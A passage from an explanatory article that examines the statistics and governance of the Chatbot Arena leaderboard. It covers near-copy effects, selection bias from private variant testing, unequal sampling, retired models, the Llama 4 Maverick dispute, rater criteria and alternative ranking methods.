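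Direct battles are therefore better evidence of whether a company's new version beats its old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, 1,000 direct votes gave the win rate to within 1.5 percentage points, while 1,000 votes against other models left a typical error of 3 points. Even with unlimited votes against other models, an error of about 2.5 points remained.

### The red bus and the blue bus

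The classic objection to Luce's requirement also involves near-copies. The economist Gérard Debreu made the point in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and then a blue bus starts running on the same route. Luce's requirement keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. But the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses. The odds of the car over the red bus would rise to 2:1, because all of the blue bus's trips would come from the red bus.

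Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern with LLM judges, which can compare three answers at once. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges from different companies made 138,400 choices. Each choice was between answers from a first model, an unrelated outsider and a third model. The third model was a near-copy of the first in one version, and an unrelated model about as strong as the near-copy in the other. The researchers rotated the order of the answers and compared the odds of a judge choosing the outsider over the first model in the two versions.

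Under Luce's rule, those odds should be the same in both versions. With the near-copy present, the outsider's odds were about 10% higher (a shift of 0.10 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16). A shift of that size would raise the outsider's share of the choices between it and the first model from 50% to 52.5%. The shift in the bus example is 0.69, about seven times as large.

Some of this shift may come from combining different prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about code, where model A always beats T, and half are requests for poems, where T always wins, so the two are even overall. If a twin of A is added, it takes half of A's wins on code and none of T's wins on poems. T's overall odds against A then double, even though the odds between them have not changed on any single prompt.

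When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, and its interval included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. In a separate set of human ratings, with up to four answers on screen, the pattern was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The test therefore gives good evidence of a red-bus effect in pooled results, but weaker evidence that individual choices violate Luce's rule.

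### Two studies that seem to disagree

In Arena's defense, correcting for near-copies hardly changed its ranking in one analysis. Bakshi and colleagues refitted the 2023–2024 votes with extra terms for related models, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. The correction applied to few votes, since about 89% were between unrelated models.

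This is strong evidence against the claim that near-copies distort the whole leaderboard, but in a list of 129 models, a correlation of 0.9999 is still compatible with roughly 10 to 25 swaps between neighbours. On the newer file, a different correction, based on how similar the answers were, moved some models by up to 21 points.

The result doesn't contradict Fleisig and colleagues, who changed which models were in the data but kept the scoring formula. Bakshi and colleagues changed the formula, using the same models and votes throughout. Switching to a better formula can leave the order of one set of models almost unchanged, even though the ordinary formula gives a different order when the set changes.

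The measures also differ, since a rank correlation summarises the whole list, whereas Fleisig and colleagues report the largest shift they could find for each model. Even if all 55 of their models had moved two places at once, the rank correlation would still have been 0.992. Fleisig and colleagues also had only about 100,000 votes, compared with 1.8 million, so random error could more easily reorder models with close scores.

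Neither study covers the text leaderboard of November 2026, which has 427 models. A single newcomer should have little effect in a field that large. If B did 10 percentage points better than A against the newcomer, and every pair of models had the same number of votes, the gap between A and B would shift by about a sixth of an Elo point. Ten similar newcomers would shift it by about 1.6 points, enough to reorder models that are almost level, and by more if the site gave the newcomers extra battles.

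## Private testing, unequal sampling and removed models

A company can test several variants of a model under codenames and publish only the one that scored best. Picking the highest score favors variants that were lucky as well as those that are better, an effect statisticians call selection bias.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer tests ten variants, all with a true score of 1,400, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which would take about 1,200 decisive votes in evenly matched battles. Any single variant is as likely to score too high as too low. But the highest measured score will be below 1,400 only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

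On average, the best score is too high by:

expected excess = m_N × standard error

Here m_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the developer can expect to publish a score about 15 points too high.

| Equal variants tested | m_N | Expected excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
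| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

The margin of error beside the score does not account for choosing the best of several variants. The whole 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying above the true score for a single variant, and a 22% chance for the best of ten equal variants.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If the true scores of the ten variants had a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error, the winner would score about 22 points above the group's average. About 11 of those points would come from higher quality and the rest from luck.

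Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias. If the site adds as many new votes as it had old ones, the 15-point excess falls to about 8. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 14 times as many new votes as old ones. The site can also remove the excess at once by discarding the old votes.

### Who was testing in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies choose their best scores in this way. They combined data from several sources, covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles.

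The researchers looked for private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and using the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. This evidence is indirect, since a model can be wrong about who made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing, while the start-up Reka had one variant and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, which the researchers submitted as part of the study.

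LMArena, as the site was then called, denied favouring anyone in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It said that, counting image models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

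LMArena also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. But in the same response it promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants. The published rules had therefore covered private testing without stating this permission, so a small lab could easily have assumed that it was allowed only one test.

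### How many points private testing is worth

The size of the gain is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because the best of 20 variants must score at least as high, on average, as the best of 10.

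LMArena objected that the researchers had simply chosen how widely the variants' scores would vary, and that this choice determined the result. The objection is sound. By the formula above, a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires the scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires 27 points.

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. The formula gives a similar expected excess from luck alone. With 50 equal variants and 3,000 votes each, it is 14 points if every vote is decisive, and 11 or 12 if 35% are ties. LMArena called the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than the gap between the top two text models in November 2026.

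Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. This is true, but chance alone would put two such copies about 12 points apart on average, and a company could still publish the higher score.

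They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so visitors probably did like one version more than the other. LMArena regards finding the better version as a useful service, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers choose their best model.

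Testing several variants privately and releasing the best one is reasonable for a developer, but it is unfair to competitors if they don't know they can do the same. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models with several private tests overtook a stronger family that had only one submission. New votes would remove the luck from the chosen variant's score, but the developer would still benefit from having picked the variant that suited Arena's visitors best.

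### Who gets the battles

A company whose models appear in more battles gets narrower margins of error and sees more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated how the site's data were divided:

| Group | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

OpenAI alone received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. LMArena disputed the figure for open models, which it quoted as 8.8%, and gave 40.9% instead. LMArena's figure included open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which the 8.8% left out. Adding the last two rows of the table gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

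These totals depend partly on how many models each company enters, so the researchers also estimated how often individual models appeared. The most frequent model from Google or OpenAI was in 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. The exact figures are doubtful because the daily samples may have been small. If the researchers collected their battles evenly over the three months, they had about 65 a day, and the highest daily share from such small samples will usually be too high, just as the best of ten scores usually is. But this would inflate every company's figure, so it doesn't explain the tenfold difference between the highest and lowest.

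LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. According to Singh and colleagues, the site had committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate. Showing strong models more often is reasonable for a chat service, but it differs from LMSYS's own active sampling rule, which favours the pairs whose results are least certain. A model with a tenth as many battles as another has a margin of error about three times as wide.

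### Training on Arena's prompts

A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt the model receives from Arena's visitors, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask the site for a 20% sample. Adding private variants brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Old prompts are useful because visitors often submit the same ones again. Removing duplicates from 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 cut the total by about 20%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, and 9% reappeared in the same or nearly the same form.

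Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to see how much such data could help. Each version received the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to check other abilities.

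| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Implied gap to Llama (Elo points) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. The researchers consider this gain a low estimate because they did not try to tune the mix.

LMArena answered, correctly, that the 112% gain on ArenaHard can't be read as a gain on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a high correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a change in training will have the same effect on both. The experiment shows that Arena data helps with prompts like Arena's. But it had no version trained on ordinary chats from another source,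 so it can't show how much of the gain came from those particular prompts and how much from more training on chats. It also doesn't show that any company trained on the data, although LMArena's policy of sharing conversations to help developers improve their models makes that likely.

### Models that left the site

The organizers had officially listed 47 of the study's 243 public models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, and called these "silently deprecated". The two groups must overlap, since together they come to more than 243. Between 158 and 196 of the inactive models were therefore missing from the official list.

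Inactivity was common among all types of model, affecting 80% of proprietary, 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. The study also says 64% of the 205 inactive models were open, but that would be 131 models, and it counts only 124 open models in total. The three rates imply a share of about 53%. Open models were inactive more often than proprietary ones, but the difference is smaller than the 64% figure suggests.

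A site has good reasons to retire models, since companies shut old ones down and battles with outdated models leave fewer for current ones. But a retired model's score is still based on the prompts users sent while it was active, and the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% by January 2025.

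An invented example shows how this can reverse an order. Models A and B have never met, but both have faced C:

| | English prompts | Other languages | When 80% are English | When 50% are English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate against C | 50% | 80% | 56% | 65% |
| B's win rate against C | 50% | 70% | 54% | 60% |

A retired model can rank below a weaker one if the mix of prompts changes after it is removed. Suppose model A does at least as well as model B on every kind of prompt, but the site retires A when 80% of prompts are in English and adds B when only half are. If A's recorded win rate is 56% and B's is 60%, the ranking puts B 29 rating points ahead. In this example, A would have led by 37 points on the newer mix of prompts.

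Retired models also affect the ratings of those that remain. Arena said in August 2025 that it keeps retired models' battles in the calculation because they help measure the models still on the site. Singh and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles among four models mostly on one task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of the other three. The researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between tasks (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation is better evidence that removing a model can change the order than that it usually does.

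Removing models can also leave no comparisons linking older models to newer ones. If no model in an older group has ever been compared with one in a newer group, adding 100 points to every score in the newer group doesn't change the predicted result of any matchup that took place, so the votes can't be used to rank one group against the other. Even when an old model and a new one share a single opponent, with 100 decisive votes on each side, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 49 points. Singh and colleagues warn that heavy removals could split Arena's record into unconnected groups. Retiring models gradually, so that each new model is compared with some established ones, makes a complete split less likely.

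### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over a privately tested model came in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Meta reported a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

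LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that it had not expected a developer to interpret the rules as Meta did. It said Meta should have stated plainly that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized to suit human preferences. LMArena added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles.

The answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version dropped from second place to fifth when the site corrected for length and formatting. It also did worse in LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which corrected for emotional tone and emoji as well. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, although The Decoder cautioned that many score differences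 in the table were marginal.

In Meta's defence, the entry had "Experimental" in its name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimized version and that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test sets.

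Leaderboard readers couldn't download the experimental version, which would have been a problem even if its score had been exactly right. This was a bigger problem than selection bias, although the version may have been one of the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted.

### What Arena changed

In its 2025 response, LMArena promised to state openly that everyone could test several variants, to mark the models it had retired, and to label some scores "provisional". The label would apply when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and would stay until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

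The first two appeared in a since-replaced version of the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in which LMArena promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. Arena introduced the label that September, as "preliminary". It covers every model that was tested anonymously and then released, no matter how many variants its maker tried. But Arena now requires only "enough" new votes instead of a fixed 2,000.

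The rules in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, can be set against the five changes that Singh and colleagues called for:

| Request | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives private results, and it may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed limit |
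| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Return to active sampling | Chances "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena became more open about private testing without restricting it much. Only one of the two models in a battle has to be public, and up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. But once testing of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

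The preliminary label warns readers about selection bias but doesn't correct the score. Arena could correct it by counting only votes cast after a model's release, since it can already filter votes by date. In July 2026 it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward, but gave no reason in its changelog.

Arena did more to address the problem that Maverick exposed. A company that wants a score before general release must now publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

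Arena says that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. That is true only as far as the product rule holds, and no weighting can even out the number of prompts that companies receive. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) cited extra battles for new or leading models as examples of its adjustments, but the October version omits these examples.

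Outsiders may also find the rankings harder to check. The 2025 policy promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but the current policy promises only part of the data.

### Deliberate vote manipulation

Dishonest voters could also raise a chosen model's rank, as both Zhao and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues found in experiments on past votes. By 2024 the site had bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and checks that compared a user's votes with past patterns. Arena has since strengthened its filters for unusual voters and for conversations that try to reveal a model's identity. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently across all votes.

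## What raters are judging when they vote

Arena asks visitors which of two answers is better and leaves them to decide what "better" means. An answer can be accurate, useful, pleasant in tone, safe or brief, and each visitor chooses how much each quality counts. Two people can therefore read the same answers carefully, agree on the qualities of each, and still vote for different ones.

In a real example from LMSYS, a visitor pasted in a multiple-choice question asking what to call the process in which plants change between a form with one set of chromosomes and a form with two. GPT-4-Turbo replied with only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". A small Llama 2 model chose the same option, explained the term and discussed why the other two options were wrong.

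Suppose two raters give these answers the same marks out of five:

| Quality | Short answer | Long answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Brevity | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Explanation | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Each rater's preference is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by the weight that rater gives the quality. Someone hurrying through a quiz might give accuracy a weight of 0.6, brevity 0.3 and explanation 0.1, and so prefer the short answer by 0.6. A student revising for an exam might instead give brevity 0.1 and explanation 0.3, and prefer the long answer by 0.6. Both care most about accuracy, but it doesn't affect their votes because the answers are equally accurate. A leaderboard reader might still take either vote as evidence of which model knows more biology.

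A biologist might give different marks, because the Llama answer describes "alternative life cycle" as stages such as larva, pupa and adult, which is metamorphosis.

Arena does not specify which prompts are used, who votes, or what criterion voters apply, and any one of these alone can change a model's score.

### The criterion

LMSYS gave human voters no grading rubric, but wrote one for an LLM judge in its 2024 paper. The judge had to correct mistakes first, then consider whether each answer was helpful, relevant and concise, then whether it was creative where needed, and finally look for missing information.

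Companies that pay for human ratings usually give raters detailed instructions. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, cites a 16-page guide that OpenAI released after InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings. He expected Arena's votes to be noisier than paid ratings because voters were told only to pick the better answer. But paid ratings are noisy too, and his rule of thumb was that a new project would throw out about a third of them.

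Asking raters about several qualities separately is one way to see what they mean by "better." Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in a project called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Their 23,404 participants were all in the US or UK. In each comparison, a participant sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models, then chose a winner or a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

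| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

Participants aged 18 to 34 rated the models as tied on task performance in 32% of comparisons but tied overall in only 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner even though they thought the models had done the task equally well. They must have based those votes on something else, such as style or the flow of the conversation.

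Participants chose their own topics, and many conversations about sports or cooking would have given them no reason to think about safety, so the 65% figure doesn't show that the models were equally safe. Petrova and colleagues conclude that judging safety requires conversations designed to bring it up.

The choice of criterion also changes the ranking. Grok 3 came second of 28 models on task performance and eighth on communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on how smoothly it handled a conversation, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust.

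### The prompts

Arena's prompts are varied. When LMSYS sorted them by topic in early 2024, it found 600 clusters, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. The topics included poetry, medical questions, SQL (a language for querying databases) and fleet management.

Varied prompts don't necessarily separate good models from bad ones. When one visitor asked which of two films came out first, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B gave the same correct answer in almost the same words. Lambert found odder prompts in the data, including one that told the model to answer as a grocery store in Washington, DC. Another visitor asked about quotas for women managers and then whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Conversations were also short, averaging 1.3 turns.

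To measure how much the topic matters, LMSYS had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several clusters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming Python games and 53.3% on film recommendations, equivalent to leads of about 585 and 23 Elo points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, and an OpenAI model was judging another OpenAI model, but the difference is too large for chance to explain. GPT-4's lead would be much smaller on a site whose visitors ask mostly about films than on a site for programmers.

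The mix of prompts varies from site to site. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts on SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). In HUMAINE, technical help of all kinds made up 2.4% of conversations, and 71.5% were requests for information. The scores could therefore differ even if the same people voted on both sites.

### The people

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 243,000 votes on Arena, an average of 2.7 each. LMSYS expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and it warned that this could bias the results. But this was only an expectation, and Lambert noted at the time that the site required no sign-in.

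HUMAINE's data suggest that a model's rank depends on who votes, and especially on the voters' age. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

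Some of this movement is chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each of the 28 models appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them. With those comparisons alone, the margin of error would be 50 to 60 Elo points, but the statistical model reduces it by also using results from other groups. The groups were of similar size, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The evidence that age has a larger effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one model fell.

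*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups also differ substantially in their preferences within Arena's own data, with one group preferring model A to B and another preferring B to A.

### How well the crowd agrees with experts

The best evidence for letting anyone vote is a comparison of crowd and expert votes that LMSYS published in 2024. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same 320 battles as LMSYS's GPT-4 judge. GPT-4-Turbo faced a small Llama 2 model in half of the battles and GPT-3.5 in the other half. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer, checked facts with search engines, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

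The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, since the experts agreed with each other only 79% to 90% of the time. It attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer, such as the biology question, and most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. In the Llama battles, the crowd chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If they had voted independently at those rates, they would still have agreed 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for each pair of raters:

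| Raters | Llama battles | By chance | GPT-3.5 battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The chance figures are approximate because they assume every vote picked a winner. But the crowd and the first expert agreed on the Llama battles only about as often as two people would have without looking at the particular answers, so the study is weak evidence that one visitor's vote matches an expert's judgement.

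The study is better evidence that the crowd can rank models correctly, since the crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to both Llama and GPT-3.5. The crowd's votes imply that GPT-4-Turbo leads Llama by about 255 Elo points, compared with 328 and 370 for the two experts. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was 203 points with the crowd and 269 and 370 with the experts. The crowd's gaps were smaller, as one would expect if some voters miss errors or vote carelessly. Both match-ups were lopsided, however, so the study doesn't show whether the crowd and experts would agree about two closely matched models.

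A more recent, less direct check compares Arena's volunteers with a paid panel. HUMAINE's paid panel ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, as did a ranking that Haghtalab and colleagues derived from Arena votes released in 2025. The runner-up was DeepSeek V3 in HUMAINE and ChatGPT-4o in the Arena ranking, but the two rankings also covered different sets of models. The panel wasn't made up of experts either, so its agreement with Arena suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro was popular beyond AI enthusiasts, not that its answers were more accurate.

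### Two populations with the same votes

When people want different things, pairwise results can hide how many of them a ranking serves badly. Haghtalab and colleagues show this by adding a second population to their example of six models, a to f:

| Population | Share of users | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | abcdef |
| 1 | 40% | fedcba |
| 2 | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

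In both populations, all 15 pairs split 60–40 in favour of the earlier letter. In population 2, for example, six of the ten groups put a above f. Neither population therefore has a cycle, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is alphabetical for both.

Suppose users try only the top three models, a, b and c. In population 2, everyone's favourite is among them, and f, the model in last place, is everyone's fourth choice. In population 1, f is the favourite of 40% of users, and those users would try only the three models they like least.

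More votes won't reveal which population is voting if the site counts each vote separately. The difference appears only when the site compares several votes from the same person. Everyone in population 1 who prefers b to a also prefers c to b, but only a quarter of the people with that preference in population 2 do.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test called local stability from research on electing committees. The top k models pass if, for every model x outside the top k:

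share of users who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

The idea is that when there are k places to fill, a model left out should get one if more than 1/k of users prefer it to every model included. With three places, the limit is a third of users. The ranking fails for population 1, where 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, but passes for population 2, where nobody prefers an outside model to all three. Putting f in third place would fix the ranking for population 1, since every user's favourite would then be in the top three.

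To test Arena's method, the researchers took the 20 highest-ranked models in a file of about 140,000 votes and ranked them separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They simulated users whose preferences clustered around these category rankings. A setting, φ, controlled how far users strayed from their category's ranking. Each pair of models that a user placed in the opposite order from the category's ranking made that user's ranking φ times as likely.

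With φ at 0.1, which keeps users close to the category rankings, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed. At 0.5 only the top five failed, and at 0.9 nothing failed, because users were too varied to form large groups. The researchers' two new ranking methods passed at every setting.

The failures at 0.1 probably did little harm. The two largest categories made up 30% of the simulated users, and both favoured an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley–Terry ranked sixth. That would explain why the top three passed, with a limit of 33%, while the top four and top five failed, with limits of 25% and 20%. But the second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category and ChatGPT-4o in the other, and Bradley–Terry ranked these two models first and second overall. Users who lost their first choice would therefore have found their second near the top. Local stability counts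 the people who would prefer a missing model without measuring how strongly they prefer it.

Each simulated user also represents a kind of prompt, since its fixed ranking is based on one category. A real person may ask for both code and poems. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Arena's ranking can fail the test than that it excludes a large group of real people.

The new methods would be hard to use on Arena because they need several votes from each user and must choose the pairs as they go. In one run, the method with a proven guarantee used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each. The other used 74,150 users with a median of five. The guarantee is also meaningless for lists of fewer than 64 models. It caps the share of users who prefer a missing model, but the cap for a list of k models is at least 64/k, which is more than 100% when k is below 64.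 The evidence for these methods is their performance in the simulations.

### Written criteria and trained raters

The most direct remedy is to tell raters what to look for and train them to apply those criteria, but this takes time. The Berkeley students took four minutes per battle. At that pace, collecting the 9,500 decisive votes needed to confirm a 10-point lead would take about 630 hours.

Written criteria don't guarantee agreement either. The four students Zhao and colleagues recruited had such criteria but still agreed little about open-ended questions. A criterion such as "good reasoning" leaves much more room for judgement than "the code passes these tests".

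If the site wants a single ranking, it also has to combine the separate criteria into one score, so someone has to choose the weights. In the biology example, a rubric that favours concise answers would make GPT-4-Turbo the winner, and a rubric for tutors would favour Llama. Raters who followed either rubric would agree with each other more often, but the winner would depend on who wrote the rubric.

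### Category leaderboards

A site can instead rank models separately for each kind of prompt, without telling raters what criterion to use. By May 2024, Arena had leaderboards for coding, longer prompts and several languages, as well as versions that left out short prompts or refusals.

The problem is that narrow categories get few votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, report that SQL questions made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would require around a million votes in total. (Dividing by 0.6% gives 500,000 to 830,000.)

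Even that ranking would be coarse. If 5,000 decisive votes are spread evenly over the 130 models in the data, they can reliably separate only models at least about 155 Elo points apart. If SQL's share hasn't changed, about 55,000 of Arena's text votes in November 2026 concerned SQL. Those votes were spread over 427 models, so at best they could separate models about 85 points apart.

### Scores for a single prompt

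Frick and colleagues avoid dividing the votes by training a language model to predict a leaderboard for any prompt. They take an existing model and replace the part that produces words with one that produces a score for each of the 130 AI models. The usual formula then applies, except that the scores depend on the prompt, z:

P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A(z) − s_B(z))))

The predictor can learn from similar prompts, so a question about SQL tables can benefit from votes on other database questions.

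To rank models for a particular company, the method predicts win rates on each of the company's prompts, averages them and fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time on code and 40% on writing. If 80% of a company's prompts are code and the rest are writing, A's average win rate is 80%, which puts it 241 points ahead. If only 20% are code, A's average win rate is 50% and the models are tied.

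The researchers trained the predictor on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested it on 41,507 others. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than giving every outcome an equal chance. The best prompt-specific version improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on equal chances. By contrast, Bakshi and colleagues tried flexible models that allowed for cycles but ignored the prompt, and these barely improved on Bradley–Terry. This suggests that much of what a single score misses depends on what the user asked.

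Frick and colleagues also built a router that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. It ran on Arena in January 2025 and took first place, 25 points above the previous leader. The gain was modest, equivalent to a 53.6% win rate against that leader, but it was measured with real votes.

A score for one prompt is a prediction, and a site will rarely have enough votes on that exact prompt to check it. The predictor also learns from the same voters as the main leaderboard. If those voters prefer long explanations to short answers on biology questions, the predictor will favour models that write long explanations, even for a company that wants short answers.

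### Recruited panels

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025 with voters from its own chat application. The application occasionally shows users another model's answer beside the one from the model they are using. Users can skip the comparison before seeing either answer. Voting is unpaid, but contributors get free access to models that would cost hundreds of dollars a month, a product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

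Scale AI collects votes during ordinary use, verifies its users and allows each only one account. It knows who they are, so it can report results by region, profession and age. But it goes too far in calling the leaderboard "globally representative", since by its own figures 88.6% of users had a college degree, 58.2% were under 35 and only 7.4% were 55 or over.

HUMAINE's sample comes closer to representing the US and UK populations. Petrova and colleagues set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the two countries' censuses. They didn't balance the panel by education or gender, and they acknowledge that people in other countries may have different preferences.

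Participants were paid £9 an hour, or about £2.25 for a comparison that took about 15 minutes. At that rate, confirming one model's 10-point lead over another would cost about £24,000 in payments to participants if 10% of comparisons were ties. Arena's 9.2 million text votes would have cost about £21 million.

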